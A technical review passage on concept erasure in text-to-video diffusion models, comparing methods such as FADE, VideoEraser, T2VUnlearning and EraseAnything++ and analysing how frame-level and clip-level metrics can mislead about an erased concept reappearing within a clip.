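# Concept erasure in text-to-video generators and temporal leakage

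## How a text-to-video model makes a clip, and what erasure asks of it

A text-to-video model turns a written prompt into a clip, usually a few seconds long. Concept erasure changes a trained model, or the procedure that runs it, so that it stops depicting one chosen thing, called the target concept, but keeps its other abilities. The target concept may be an object, a person's face, a painter's style, a kind of unsafe content or a movement, as in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026). Researchers first developed erasure for image generators. In video, the target concept can be missing from most of a clip and still appear in some frames, which cannot happen in a single image. Researchers call this temporal leakage, concept drift or frame reactivation, among other names.

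People want to erase concepts from these models because of what the models learn in training. In *VideoEraser*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite artists' fears that anyone can now copy their style, deepfake videos of celebrities that manipulate public opinion, and clips of nudity or violence. Some of this learning is deliberate. In *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's Wan Team reports gathering images of thousands of celebrities, landmarks and film characters so that its captioning model would recognise them. That model then wrote the descriptions for the training videos.

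Blocking bad prompts is easier than altering a model, and it helps. But Chen and Feng (2026) note in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* that a prompt can invoke a concept through an alias or a descriptive paraphrase that contains no blocked word. A safety checker that screens the finished clip sits outside the model, and Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EraseAnything++* that users easily bypass it.

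Retraining on filtered data is expensive, even if it sounds more thorough. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) presents $200,000 as a strikingly low price for training a commercial-level video model, and a developer who retrained from scratch would face a similar bill for every new request. Fan and colleagues report that filtering the training set of Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, noticeably hurt the model. Filtering also doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer produce the concept. The Wan Team filtered all its training data using scores for explicit content, yet Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, still included nudity among the 16 concepts they set out to erase from Wan2.1.

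### Latent frames and denoising steps

An erasure method starts from a pretrained video model, called the backbone. The backbones in this literature have three main parts: a compressor, a text encoder and a denoising network.

The compressor (a variational autoencoder) is needed because raw video is too large to generate directly. Wan's compressor shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, but encodes the first frame as its own latent frame, so a clip of 1 + T frames becomes 1 + T/4 latent frames. An 81-frame clip, about five seconds at 16 frames per second, becomes 21 latent frames. Each latent frame after the first represents a quarter of a second of video. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, two other open backbones, compress by the same factors.

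Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Residual Prediction* that an error in an early latent frame of Wan's compressor spreads to the last frame of a five-second clip, because the compressor reconstructs later positions partly from earlier ones. Someone who sees the target concept in visible frame 60 therefore cannot trace it to a single latent frame by dividing by four.

Generation begins with random noise in the shape of the compressed clip, which is 21 latent frames in the example. The denoising network takes in the whole block along with the prompt and estimates the direction toward a clean clip, and a sampler moves the block a little in that direction. Each pass is one denoising step, and Li and colleagues use 50. After the last step, the compressor's decoder turns the latent frames into pictures.

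In the standard design, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, all positions in the clip share one noise level and the sampler produces them together, so each denoising step acts on the whole clip. In a 50-step run, the opening and the ending are equally noisy after step 10, and both are finished after step 50. Xu and colleagues write the latent variable as $z_t^f$, with $f$ for the frame and $t$ for the denoising step. With 21 latent frames and 50 steps there are 1,050 such pairs, and an erasure method can act on any subset of them. Weakening a concept during the early steps affects every frame, so it is a different intervention from weakening the concept in the early frames. The choice matters because, according to Li and colleagues, the early, noisy steps settle structure while the late ones refine texture. In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe target concepts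 as emerging gradually and varying across both frames and denoising steps.

Papers differ in the direction of $t$, which can confuse readers comparing them. Xu and colleagues use a larger $t$ to mean more noise, while in *Wan*, $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is the clean clip.

Causal models generate a clip in order, chunk by chunk, and condition each chunk on the ones before it. The backbones discussed below instead denoise the whole clip jointly.

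### How the prompt enters, and what keeps frames alike

A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Tan, 2024) names CLIP and T5 as the two common encoders and notes that some video models share a frozen encoder with an image model. HunyuanVideo instead uses a multimodal language model, and CLIP provides an overall summary of the prompt.

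The denoising network also cuts the latent clip into tokens. For Wan at 832 × 480 pixels, each latent frame yields 30 × 52 = 1,560 patches, for a total of 32,760 tokens in the 81-frame clip. Attention moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query, which the network compares with the keys of other tokens. The token then receives an average of their values, weighted by how well its query matches each key.

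In cross-attention, the video tokens supply the queries and the prompt supplies the keys and values, so text enters the video through separate layers. In joint attention, the network puts text and video tokens into one sequence, and every token attends to every other. The difference matters for erasure because several methods from image models edit only the layers where text enters. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes recent video models as having dropped cross-attention, which is true of CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, but Wan still uses it.

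Attention across frames keeps a dog looking like the same dog from the first second to the last. Older models added it by extending an image generator built as a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through several resolutions and then enlarges it again. Blattmann and colleagues (2023), in *Align your Latents*, inserted temporal layers into a frozen image model and trained only those layers. Skipping them recovers the original image model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnimateDiff*, had the image layers process each frame separately and added a motion module that attends only along the time axis. The *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (2023) describes a block with spatial and temporal versions of both convolution and attention. According to *FETV* (2023), a benchmark of video generators, ModelScope extends Stable Diffusion, and ZeroScope starts from ModelScope's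 weights.

*CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving head to illustrate a weakness of separate spatial and temporal attention. Temporal attention links a patch only to the same position in other frames. If the head has moved by the next frame, its new patch has no direct link to its old one, and the information has to travel through background patches. This makes large movements inconsistent. CogVideoX therefore uses full spatiotemporal attention, in which any patch of any frame can draw on any other. Wan and HunyuanVideo do the same, and Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports that full attention outperformed the divided kind. All three models are diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net with a stack of attention blocks. Full attention also means that any remnant of a target concept in one frame can directly affect all the others.

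| Backbone | Network | How the prompt enters | Output | Erasure studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, LaVie, ModelScope, ZeroScope | U-Net with temporal layers | cross-attention | noise | Xu and colleagues |
| CogVideoX | diffusion transformer | T5, joint attention | velocity | Xu and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; Chen and Feng; Li and colleagues |
| HunyuanVideo | diffusion transformer | multimodal language model, joint attention | velocity | Ye and colleagues; Li and colleagues (version 1.5) |
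| Open-Sora | diffusion transformer | T5 | velocity | Fan and colleagues |
| Wan | diffusion transformer | umT5, cross-attention | velocity | Li and colleagues (version 2.1); Chen and Feng (version 2.2) |

The fourth column reflects a difference in what the networks are trained to predict. Some predict the noise in the latent clip, and others predict a velocity, which is roughly the direction from noise to clean clip. Researchers write erasure losses for both types.

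### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a denoising network follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for image models. During training they randomly drop the condition (in a video model, the prompt), so that one network learns to predict both with it and without it. During generation the sampler asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

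$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + w\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Here $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon(z_t, p)$ the prediction with prompt $p$, and $w$ the guidance scale. Take one of the roughly two million numbers that make up the 21 latent frames. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for it without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $w = 5$, the scale Li and colleagues use, the guided value is 0.20 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.70. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is one lower: 5 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.20 gives the same 0.70.)

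Guidance amplifies small remnants of an erased concept as much as it amplifies everything else in the prompt. Suppose erasure has removed almost all of the target concept from a model, and naming it in the prompt now shifts that number by only 0.02. Guidance increases the shift to 0.10.

Guidance can also be used for erasure, because replacing the unprompted prediction with one for the target concept steers the clip away from that concept. Not every backbone allows this replacement. The Tencent team trained a version of HunyuanVideo to produce the guided prediction in a single pass, which makes generation about 1.9 times faster but leaves no separate unprompted prediction to replace.

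### Three demands on an erased model

An erased model must omit the target concept when prompted for it, keep it out of every frame, and still generate everything else as before. A model that returned a grey screen for every prompt would meet only the first two requirements, and the unedited model meets only the third.

Erasure has to work for longer prompts as well as for the concept's bare name. Ye and colleagues found that after fine-tuning with the image-model recipe, a model that had unlearned "beagle dog" still generated accurate beagles for "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Such prompts are the normal case, because current video systems often use a language model to expand the user's words into a detailed description before generation starts. Ye and colleagues argue that this also makes fixes that only adjust the prompt much less effective. Erasure also requires a concept that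 the backbone could generate before editing. Li and colleagues dropped the tench, a fish, from a standard set of ten object classes because unedited Wan2.1 cannot generate one.

The second demand, that the concept stay out of every frame, does not apply to image models. If the concept survives in four of 81 frames, 95 per cent of the frames are clean, but a viewer still sees it for a quarter of a second. When the concept is nudity or a real person's face, the clean frames seem little reassurance. Chen and Feng hold that residue in a few frames can make the whole clip a failure, and Li and colleagues object that clip-level averages hide such residue.

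Preservation, the third requirement, depends partly on how it is defined. For a prompt unrelated to the target, the output should match what the unedited model would have made. A prompt that names the target has to produce something different, so researchers must decide what should stay the same. Chen and Feng delete the concept words from the prompt and measure how well the clip fits the rest. They also count how often a person in the original clip is still there after erasure, so that a method gets no credit for removing nudity by removing the person. Researchers call such excess removal over-erasure.

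Erasure should also preserve motion, and checking single frames can easily miss its loss. If removing a garbage truck from a street scene also freezes the pedestrians, the clip has lost something the user asked for, even if every frame looks fine on its own. Fan and colleagues report that VideoEraser tends to produce weak movement or near-static clips in which the action in the prompt never happens, and that T2VUnlearning often makes the main subject vanish or degrade along with the target. They were introducing a rival method, so their assessment is not neutral.

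## Deciding what counts as a clean clip: frame scores and clip scores

To test whether an erased model keeps the target concept out of every frame, researchers generate clips from prompts that name the concept and run a detector over the frames. The detector is usually an image classifier for objects and a specialised network called NudeNet for nudity. For $N$ clips of $F$ frames each, it gives frame $f$ of clip $i$ a score $s_{i,f}$ between 0 and 1. Many papers then flag a frame if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, setting $z_{i,f} = 1$ for flagged frames and $z_{i,f} = 0$ for the rest.

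Papers condense this table in different ways, and the choice can reverse the order of two methods.

### The scores

The frame-average rate is the share of all frames that the detector flags:

$$A = \frac{1}{NF}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{f=1}^{F} z_{i,f}$$

Liao and colleagues use this version for objects and styles. Li and colleagues average the raw scores $s_{i,f}$ without a threshold. The two versions can give different results. For example, a clip whose frames all score 0.4 gets 0.4 when the raw scores are averaged, but 0 with a threshold of 0.5.

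The any-frame rate is the share of clips with at least one flagged frame:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{f} z_{i,f}$$

Li and colleagues also take the highest score in each clip, the peak-frame score $P_i$, and subtract the clip's average from it. They call the difference the reactivation gap:

$$P_i = \max_f s_{i,f}, \qquad G_i = P_i - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} s_{i,f}$$

A large gap means that the concept is much stronger in some frame than in the clip as a whole.

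Fan and colleagues wanted to measure how often a concept turns up after a clean start. Their Concept Drift Rate treats the first tenth of a clip, rounded up to $K = \lceil 0.1F \rceil$ frames, as the start. That is 13 frames in their 129-frame clips. Let $a_i = 1$ if the detector flags none of those $K$ frames, and $r_i = 1$ if it flags any later frame. Then

$$\mathrm{CDR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

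Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, a protocol for testing what an erased model can still generate, keep the time axis. They average the scores at each frame position over all clips and plot the result as a curve:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,f}$$

The mean height of this curve is the average raw score across frames, so the curve shows how much each part of the clip contributes to that average.

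### Two models with the same average

Suppose two erased models each make 100 clips of 80 frames, and a perfect detector scores each frame 1 if it shows the target concept and 0 if it doesn't. Model A shows the concept in every frame of 5 clips and never in the other 95. Model B shows it only in frames 77 to 80 of every clip. Each model has 400 frames scored 1 out of 8,000.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
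|---|---|---|
| Frame-average rate | 5% | 5% |
| Any-frame rate | 5% | 100% |
| Mean peak-frame score | 5% | 100% |
| Mean reactivation gap | 0 points | 95 points |
| Concept Drift Rate | 0% (0 of 95 clips) | 100% (100 of 100 clips) |
| Detection curve | 5% at every frame | 0% up to frame 76, then 100% |

Model B shows the concept only briefly, but every user sees it. If the concept is a real person's face, none of model B's clips are usable, while 95 of model A's are. Model A's failures are also easier to catch, because a filter that checks one frame per clip would find all five. If the concept is a golf ball, some users might prefer model B.

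The reactivation gap and the drift rate are both zero for model A, even though erasure failed completely in five of its clips. Neither score is enough to show that a model is clean without a second measure.

### What a frame average can rule out

On the same clips, with the same detector and threshold, the any-frame rate can never be lower than the frame-average rate. Within one clip, the share of flagged frames is at most 1, and the clip counts as a full 1 in the any-frame rate as soon as that share is above 0. Averaging over clips keeps the order. There is also an upper limit, because a leaking clip must have at least one flagged frame out of $F$:

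$$A \le L \le \min(1,\, F A)$$

This range is very wide for clips of realistic length. Li and colleagues had a multimodal language model answer yes or no to whether each frame contained the target object, and after erasure with FADE it answered yes for 4.8 per cent of frames. Anything from 4.8 to 100 per cent of their 81-frame clips could therefore contain the object. The frame average would have to fall below 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent, to rule out the possibility that every clip leaks, and to about 0.12 per cent to guarantee that no more than one clip in ten does.

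The nudity result is also a share of frames. FADE reduced that share from 84 to 19 per cent, so by the same detector at least 19 per cent of the clips still contain nudity, and the true share could be far higher.

"Nudity rate" means different things in different papers, so readers can easily miss the distinction between frame scores and clip scores. Fan and colleagues use it for the share of frames that NudeNet flags, while Liao and colleagues use it for the share of clips with at least one flagged frame. Liao and colleagues' formula is easy to misread because it first computes the flagged share of each clip's frames, then counts the clip if that share is above zero. They call the share of flagged frames within one clip the "video-level detection score".

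Both teams tested T2VUnlearning on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures. Fan and colleagues report a nudity rate of 6.97 per cent on Open-Sora, and Liao and colleagues report 5.8 per cent on CogVideoX-2B. The similarity is not enough to show a replication, because the 6.97 per cent is a share of frames. With 129 frames per clip, nudity could appear in anywhere from about 7 per cent of the clips to all of them.

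### When the ranking flips

In results from Li and colleagues, the average and the peak support different conclusions. FADE includes a small component that varies the strength of suppression from frame to frame. When they removed it, the average object score improved slightly, from 4.9 to 4.2, but the mean reactivation gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5.

Each clip's peak is its frame average plus its gap, so the mean peak is the sum of the means of those two values. It is 4.9 + 2.7 = 7.6 for the full method and 4.2 + 8.5 = 12.7 without the component. Someone choosing by the frame average would pick the version without the component, which has the worse mean peak.

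These are averages of raw scores, so 12.7 doesn't mean that 12.7 per cent of the clips leak. With a mean peak of 0.127, at most 25.4 per cent of the clips can contain a frame that scores 0.5 or more (0.127 / 0.5 = 0.254). For the full method, the maximum is 15 per cent.

The same ablation shows why the gap should be reported with the average. Another variant, which skips FADE's first stage (a one-step edit to the weights), has a gap of 8.2, but its average is 17.1, so its mean peak is 25.3. Judged by the gap alone, it would look slightly better than the version above, which has a gap of 8.5 but half the peak. A third variant, one adapter trained on all the concepts together, has the lowest average (1.8) and the lowest gap (0.9), but it severely damaged the model. On neutral prompts, the Fréchet Video Distance between its clips and real video (lower is better) rose from 158.8 to 729.1.

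Li and colleagues report the gap in this ablation, but they compare FADE with the eight other methods using only frame averages. VideoEraser, the strongest of those eight, averages 15.5 per cent on the same objects. Without its peak scores, readers can't tell whether the erased objects persist in a few clips or reappear briefly in many.

### A check on published tables

Liao and colleagues report frame averages and any-frame rates for the same methods on the same backbones, so their results can be checked against the inequality. Their figures for CogVideoX-2B are below. Negative prompting uses guidance to steer generation away from the target, and SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embeddings without training.

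| Method | Objects, share of frames | Objects, share of clips | Styles, share of frames | Styles, share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.8% | 73% | 96.8% | 92% |
| Negative prompting | 36.6% | 53% | 85.5% | 94% |
| SAFREE | 51.9% | 72% | 68.8% | 64% |
| VideoEraser | 9.0% | 59% | 46.7% | 37% |
| T2VUnlearning | 4.4% | 31% | 42.6% | 15% |
| CleanVideo | 1.4% | 10% | 36.4% | 6% |

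If the unedited model shows the object in 83.8 per cent of frames, at least 83.8 per cent of its clips must contain it, but the table has 73 per cent. The style figures are further apart. T2VUnlearning leaves the artist's style in 42.6 per cent of frames but only 15 per cent of clips, and CleanVideo itself leaves it in 36.4 per cent of frames but 6 per cent of clips. Across all three backbones, with the object results averaged over the ten classes, the clip figure is lower than the frame figure in 15 of the 36 pairs. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different clips, prompts, examined frames or detector settings.

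Frame sampling alone is unlikely to explain why the any-frame rate is only a third of the frame average. Even if the any-frame rate were based on one random frame from each clip, the two figures would be close. The style detector is a more plausible cause. For the frame averages, GPT-4o had to choose one of five artists and could not answer "none of these", so it named an artist even for frames with no trace of any painter. Random guessing would give an average near 20 per cent.

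Each column can still rank methods under its own conditions, and CleanVideo comes first in all four. But the table can't support conclusions that combine columns. For example, VideoEraser leaves the object in far fewer frames than negative prompting (9.0 against 36.6 per cent) but in slightly more clips (59 against 53 per cent). If both columns came from the same 17-frame clips, a leaking clip would contain the object in only two or three frames on average with VideoEraser, and in about twelve with negative prompting. This would be a real example of the contrast between models A and B, but the mismatches elsewhere in the table make it no more than a hint.

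### What the drift rate leaves out

The Concept Drift Rate excludes every clip that shows the concept in its first tenth, however bad the clip is. Fan and colleagues saw that this gives each method a different denominator, so they also published the share of clips that start clean. With that share, $c$, one can recover the any-frame rate, because a clip that leaks either starts dirty or starts clean and drifts:

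$$L = (1 - c) + c \cdot \mathrm{CDR}$$

They tested nudity on two sets of prompts and tested objects under two detection rules, but they give $c$ only as an average over the four tests, so the last column below is approximate.

| Method on Open-Sora | Clips that start clean | Drift rate, mean of four tests | Any-frame rate, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | 78.4% | 10.4% | 30% |
| T2VUnlearning | 85.9% | 6.7% | 20% |
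| EraseAnything++ without propagation | 88.2% | 18.5% | 28% |
| EraseAnything++ | 90.6% | 5.4% | 14% |

The version of EraseAnything++ without propagation cleans only the first frame. Its drift rate is nearly twice VideoEraser's, but the two methods leak in about the same share of clips. VideoEraser's leaking clips more often show the erased concept from the start, and the drift rate doesn't count those clips. With T2VUnlearning, 20 of every 100 clips leak, and about 14 of those 20 show the concept from the start.

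Excluding clips can also lower the drift rate when the detector flags more frames. For objects, Fan and colleagues used a strict rule, under which the target must be the classifier's first guess, and a loose one, under which it may be any of the first five. The loose rule flags every frame that the strict rule flags, so switching to it cannot lower an any-frame rate. Yet the drift rate fell for all four methods, including from 14.72 to 9.15 per cent for VideoEraser and from 6.71 to 3.89 per cent for EraseAnything++. Most likely, the loose rule finds the target in more of the opening frames, which excludes those clips from the calculation.

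A clip can also count as drift because of its prompt. If the prompt describes a skydiver who opens a parachute halfway through, and the erased model draws the parachute on schedule, the clip counts as drift even though the erasure never worked. Fan and colleagues found that the target was missing from the first frame of the unedited model's clips for 32 per cent of the prompts in their main nudity set and 22 per cent of the object prompts. On those prompts EraseAnything++ had a nudity drift rate of 9.01 per cent, against 6.32 per cent where the target was visible from the first frame. They conclude that targets which emerge late are somewhat harder to keep suppressed. That may be so, but the rate could also be higher because a late target leaves the opening clean without any help from the erasure method. Restricting the drift rate to prompts whose unedited clip shows the target in the opening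 would separate the two explanations.

### Reading a detection curve

Of these scores, only the per-frame curve shows when the concept appears in a clip. Xie and colleagues look for three shapes: a delayed onset, in which the concept is absent at first and appears later; a resurgence in the middle of the clip; and a steady rise to the end. They compare the curves of the unedited model with those of the erased model before and after a deliberate attempt to recover the concept. On CogVideoX-2B, nudity scores rose gradually over the clip with either negative prompting or SAFREE, even without a recovery attempt. For parachutes, the same two methods gave jagged curves, while the curve for T2VUnlearning stayed flat near zero.

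Averaging over clips can hide the pattern that the curve is meant to show. If model B's four bad frames fell at a random place in each clip, its curve would be roughly flat at 5 per cent, the same as model A's. This weakens one inference in *PROBE*. The nudity curves vary little from frame to frame (a variance of about 0.0001 under negative prompting), and Xie and colleagues interpret this as continuous leakage rather than isolated frames. But isolated frames at different times in different clips would also average out to a smooth line. Plotting the whole table, with one row per clip and one column per frame, would distinguish between the two.

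The heights of the curves aren't on a common scale either, so a nudity curve at 0.25 can't be compared directly with a face curve at 0.25. For objects, Xie and colleagues use the classifier's confidence when the target is its first guess and zero otherwise. For nudity, they use the highest detection probability in the frame, without a threshold, and for faces they use a similarity score.

### Length, false alarms and sampling

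The any-frame rate comes closest of these scores to what a viewer would call a clean clip, but it depends heavily on how many frames the tester examines. Longer clips give the concept more chances to appear and the detector more chances to be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another, a model with perfect erasure would have an any-frame rate of $1 - 0.99^F$ over $F$ frames. This is 16 per cent for the 17-frame clips of Liao and colleagues, 56 per cent for the 81-frame clips of Li and colleagues and 73 per cent for the 129-frame clips of Fan and colleagues. Real detector errors cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the inflation should be smaller, but any-frame rates still can't be compared across clip lengths. The peak-frame score has the same weakness, since one wrong frame is enough to set it.

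Examining fewer frames causes the opposite error. A tester who checks every tenth frame of model B's clips, from frame 1 to frame 71, finds no bad frames. If the four bad frames fell at random places, the same sampling would catch about 40 per cent of the clips, lowering the any-frame rate from 100 per cent to about 40. The frame average would stay near 5 per cent, because sparse sampling makes an average noisier without lowering it.

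The number of clips matters too. Li and colleagues made 25 clips for each object, which gives 2,025 frames, but frames from the same clip are nearly identical. If none of 25 independent clips leaks, the true share of clips with at least one leaking frame could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean clips.

### Which score for which purpose

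Testers should judge a model by its any-frame rate when one glimpse of the erased concept does harm, as with nudity or a real person's face. They should check every frame of clips as long as those users will get, and run the same detector on harmless clips to learn how much of the rate is false alarms. A high frame average is enough to reject a model, but the average can't replace the any-frame rate.

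For a painter's style or an everyday object, the frame average is usually good enough for ranking methods. A style tends to cover the whole clip, and when there are few clips, the average is steadier than a clip score.

Someone developing an erasure method needs to know where it fails. Comparing the mean peak with the average shows whether the residue is concentrated in a few frames, and the detection curve shows whether those frames fall at a consistent point in the clip. The drift rate suits methods that clean the opening and try to carry that clean state into later frames, as long as it is reported with the share of clean openings.

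All of these numbers come from the same table of raw detector scores, which the tester already has. Publishing that table with the clips' prompts would let readers compute whichever score they need, at their own threshold.

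## When and why an erased concept returns within a clip

Some clips from an erased model show the target concept from the first frame to the last because the erasure failed. In others, the concept is missing for part of the clip. It may appear late or only for a few frames in the middle, grow gradually stronger, or flicker from one frame to the next. Researchers have reported all four patterns, but the quality of their evidence varies widely.

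The best measurements are of late return. Fan and colleagues tested nudity prompts on Open-Sora and found that, among clips with no nudity in the first tenth, nudity appeared later in 12.48 per cent with VideoEraser and 7.86 per cent with T2VUnlearning. This drift rate includes a return in any later frame, so it doesn't distinguish lasting returns from momentary ones.

The evidence for bursts in mid-clip is mostly pictures. Li and colleagues show a parachute that resurfaces after a low-rank refusal vector (an edit to the weights that needs no training) and an English springer, a breed of dog, that resurfaces under VideoEraser. They say visible flicker often accompanies such returns, but they don't say how often the returns happen. Their reactivation gap doesn't measure this either. The mean gap of 8.5 points without FADE's frame-by-frame control could come from one clip in twelve with a single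 unmistakable frame, or from a slight rise in every clip. The gap also doesn't show where in the clip the peak falls.

### PROBE's curves under ordinary prompts

The evidence for slow build-up and flicker comes from the detection curves that Xie and colleagues present in *PROBE*. Only the curves from before any recovery attempt are relevant to what a normal user would see. The clips had 49 frames for nudity and 17 for objects and faces on CogVideoX-2B, and 25 frames on CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.2-5B.

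The only object curves are for the parachute on CogVideoX-2B. They are jagged under negative prompting and SAFREE, which act only during generation, and flat under T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model. Even with T2VUnlearning, "parachute" was the classifier's top prediction in 8.8 per cent of frames, compared with 33.2 per cent with negative prompting, 24.1 per cent with SAFREE and 69.4 per cent for the unedited model. T2VUnlearning was less effective on churches, which remained in 19.1 per cent of frames.

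The flat curve may not carry over to other backbones either. On Wan2.1, Li and colleagues measured an average parachute score of 88.4 after T2VUnlearning, only about 10 points below the unedited model's 98.3. They scored frames differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference between the studies.

Some of the flicker may come from the scoring. Xie and colleagues count the classifier's confidence in "parachute" only when that is its top guess, so a frame's score drops to zero when parachute falls to second place, even if the picture has hardly changed. They also seem to have used few clips. Nearly all the percentages in their object results are multiples of 1/340, which suggests 20 clips of 17 frames for each object. If one of 20 clips goes from 0 to a confidence of 0.5, the curve moves by 0.025. The variance they report for object erasure with SAFREE is 0.0007, a standard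 deviation of 0.026, so the curve could look jagged even if parachute became or stopped being the top guess in only one clip at a time.

CogVideoX's compressor represents those 17 frames as five latent frames, so many of the jumps fall between visible frames that share a latent frame. The decoder or the classifier may cause those jumps, and the denoising network may never have dropped the concept.

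Nudity scores rise gradually over the clip. Xie and colleagues tested faces only with T2VUnlearning, and they describe the curves as flat. They suggest this is because a face occupies a small region, and once erasure has disrupted it, clothing and background don't hold enough information to rebuild it in later frames. But T2VUnlearning also gave a flat curve for parachutes. The flatness could just as well come from the method, since there are no face curves for negative prompting or SAFREE to compare.

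### How far the scores actually move

Xie and colleagues call temporal re-emergence a failure in which "suppressed concepts progressively resurface across frames". Their own variances allow a check on that wording. If a score rises in a straight line by $\Delta$ over $F$ frames, its variance between frames is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\Delta^2 (F+1)}{12\,(F-1)}$$

Solving for $\Delta$ gives the largest steady rise consistent with each published variance. The last column below fully accounts for rounding in the variance.

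| Concept and backbone | Frames | Erasure method | Mean score | Variance | Steady rise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 49 | negative prompting | 0.257 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 49 | T2VUnlearning | 0.121 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 25 | negative prompting | 0.366 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 25 | T2VUnlearning | 0.136 | 0.0000 | 0.02 |
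| Objects, CogVideoX-2B | 17 | SAFREE | 0.051 | 0.0007 | 0.09 |
| Faces, CogVideoX-2B | 17 | T2VUnlearning | 0.265 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |
| Faces, CogVideoX-5B | 25 | T2VUnlearning | 0.092 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |

With negative prompting on CogVideoX-2B, the average nudity score rises from about 0.24 in the first frame to at most 0.28 in the last. NudeNet still flagged 42.8 per cent of all frames, against 56.1 per cent for the unedited model. The concept leaks throughout the clip and only slightly more at the end, so "resurface" is too strong a word. The rise is a fault of the erasure only if the unedited model's score rises less, since a prompt that describes someone undressing should produce a rising nudity score in any model.

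The variances also don't separate the curves that rise from those that don't. The face curves, described as flat, have four times the variance of the nudity curve, described as rising. This is possible because variance measures the size of the changes, not their direction, and because the two scores are on different scales. The variance is therefore no evidence of a trend. Subtracting the average score of the first quarter of the clip from that of the last quarter would be a better test.

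Clip length makes the contrast between flickering objects and drifting nudity even less certain. At the nudity curve's rate, a 17-frame clip would drift by at most 0.014, about half the standard deviation of the object curve under SAFREE. Objects could therefore be drifting just as fast without the drift being visible.

Two other claims in *PROBE* need qualifying. Xie and colleagues cite parachute peaks at frames 3, 9 and 11 as consistent with delayed onset and mid-clip resurgence, but those peaks are in the curves from after the recovery attempt. They also call re-emergence invisible to frame-level metrics, but their curves consist of frame-level scores, and averaging those scores over frames is what hides the re-emergence.

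None of this rules out dramatic returns in individual clips, because the curves average over clips.

### What could bring the concept back

Both Fan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues attribute the concept's return to attention between frames, which keeps a subject looking the same throughout the clip. Suppose the edited network still adds a faint trace of a parachute to a few patches of one frame. At the next denoising step, patches in other frames that show the same part of the sky produce queries that match those patches, so they take in some of the trace. Guidance then amplifies any part of the trace that depends on the prompt. After 50 steps, a parachute could be visible in many frames.

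Attention could well carry traces of an erased concept between frames, but that doesn't explain why the concept should return late in the clip. When the sampler denoises all frames together, attention runs in both directions, so a trace can pass from the last frame to the first as easily as the reverse. Fan and colleagues describe the first frame as "causally upstream of the rest of the clip", which is true when a model continues from a given first frame but not when it denoises the whole clip at once. Wan's compressor does work in one direction, which may partly explain the late return.

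Attention could also help erasure. If 75 frames are clean and six are not, attention should pull the six towards the clean ones. A short burst that survives all 50 denoising steps therefore suggests that something, probably the prompt, keeps reintroducing the concept in those frames.

An erased concept can return partway through a clip because most erasure methods edit every frame with equal strength, while the concept may be stronger in some frames than in others. Suppose its strength in four parts of a clip is 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, and the edit subtracts 0.5 from each. The concept disappears from the first, second and fourth parts but remains at 0.4 in the third. An edit of 0.9 would remove it from all four, but it would be far stronger than three of them need and would do more damage to the rest of the picture.

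This explanation fits mid-clip bursts best, and it has some experimental support. The gap tripled when Li and colleagues removed the component that varies suppression over time. That component receives only the frame's position and the denoising step, not the picture, so it can learn only a fixed schedule for each concept, such as stronger suppression near the end. If a fixed schedule helps this much, the leaks in their clips probably fall at fairly regular positions.

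Liao and colleagues tested the same idea with a control that does depend on the picture. On HunyuanVideo, their full method left nudity in 7.5 per cent of clips, compared with 14.2 per cent when they applied the same edit uniformly. When they switched off only the part of the control that responds to visual content, nudity remained in 9.8 per cent. They did this by fixing that part's output at one half, which also caps the edit at half strength, so some of the increase may come from a weaker edit. The control also varies over regions of the picture and denoising steps as well as over frames, so these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from following the concept through time.

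The illustration of a concept that "emerges progressively" shows it forming between denoising steps 10 and 40, so it is not evidence that the concept grows stronger as the clip plays.

**Motion wording.** A one-step weight edit usually starts from the concept's bare name. Li and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "parachute drifting" gives a text vector that points in a somewhat different direction, so the edit only partly catches it. Their formula shows why. Let $W$ be the weights that turn a text vector into a key or a value, $c$ the vector for "parachute" and $c^*$ the vector for its replacement. With a single target and no protected phrases, the edited weights $W'$ act on any text vector $x$ as follows:

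$$W'x = Wx + \frac{c \cdot x}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \rho}\,(Wc^* - Wc)$$

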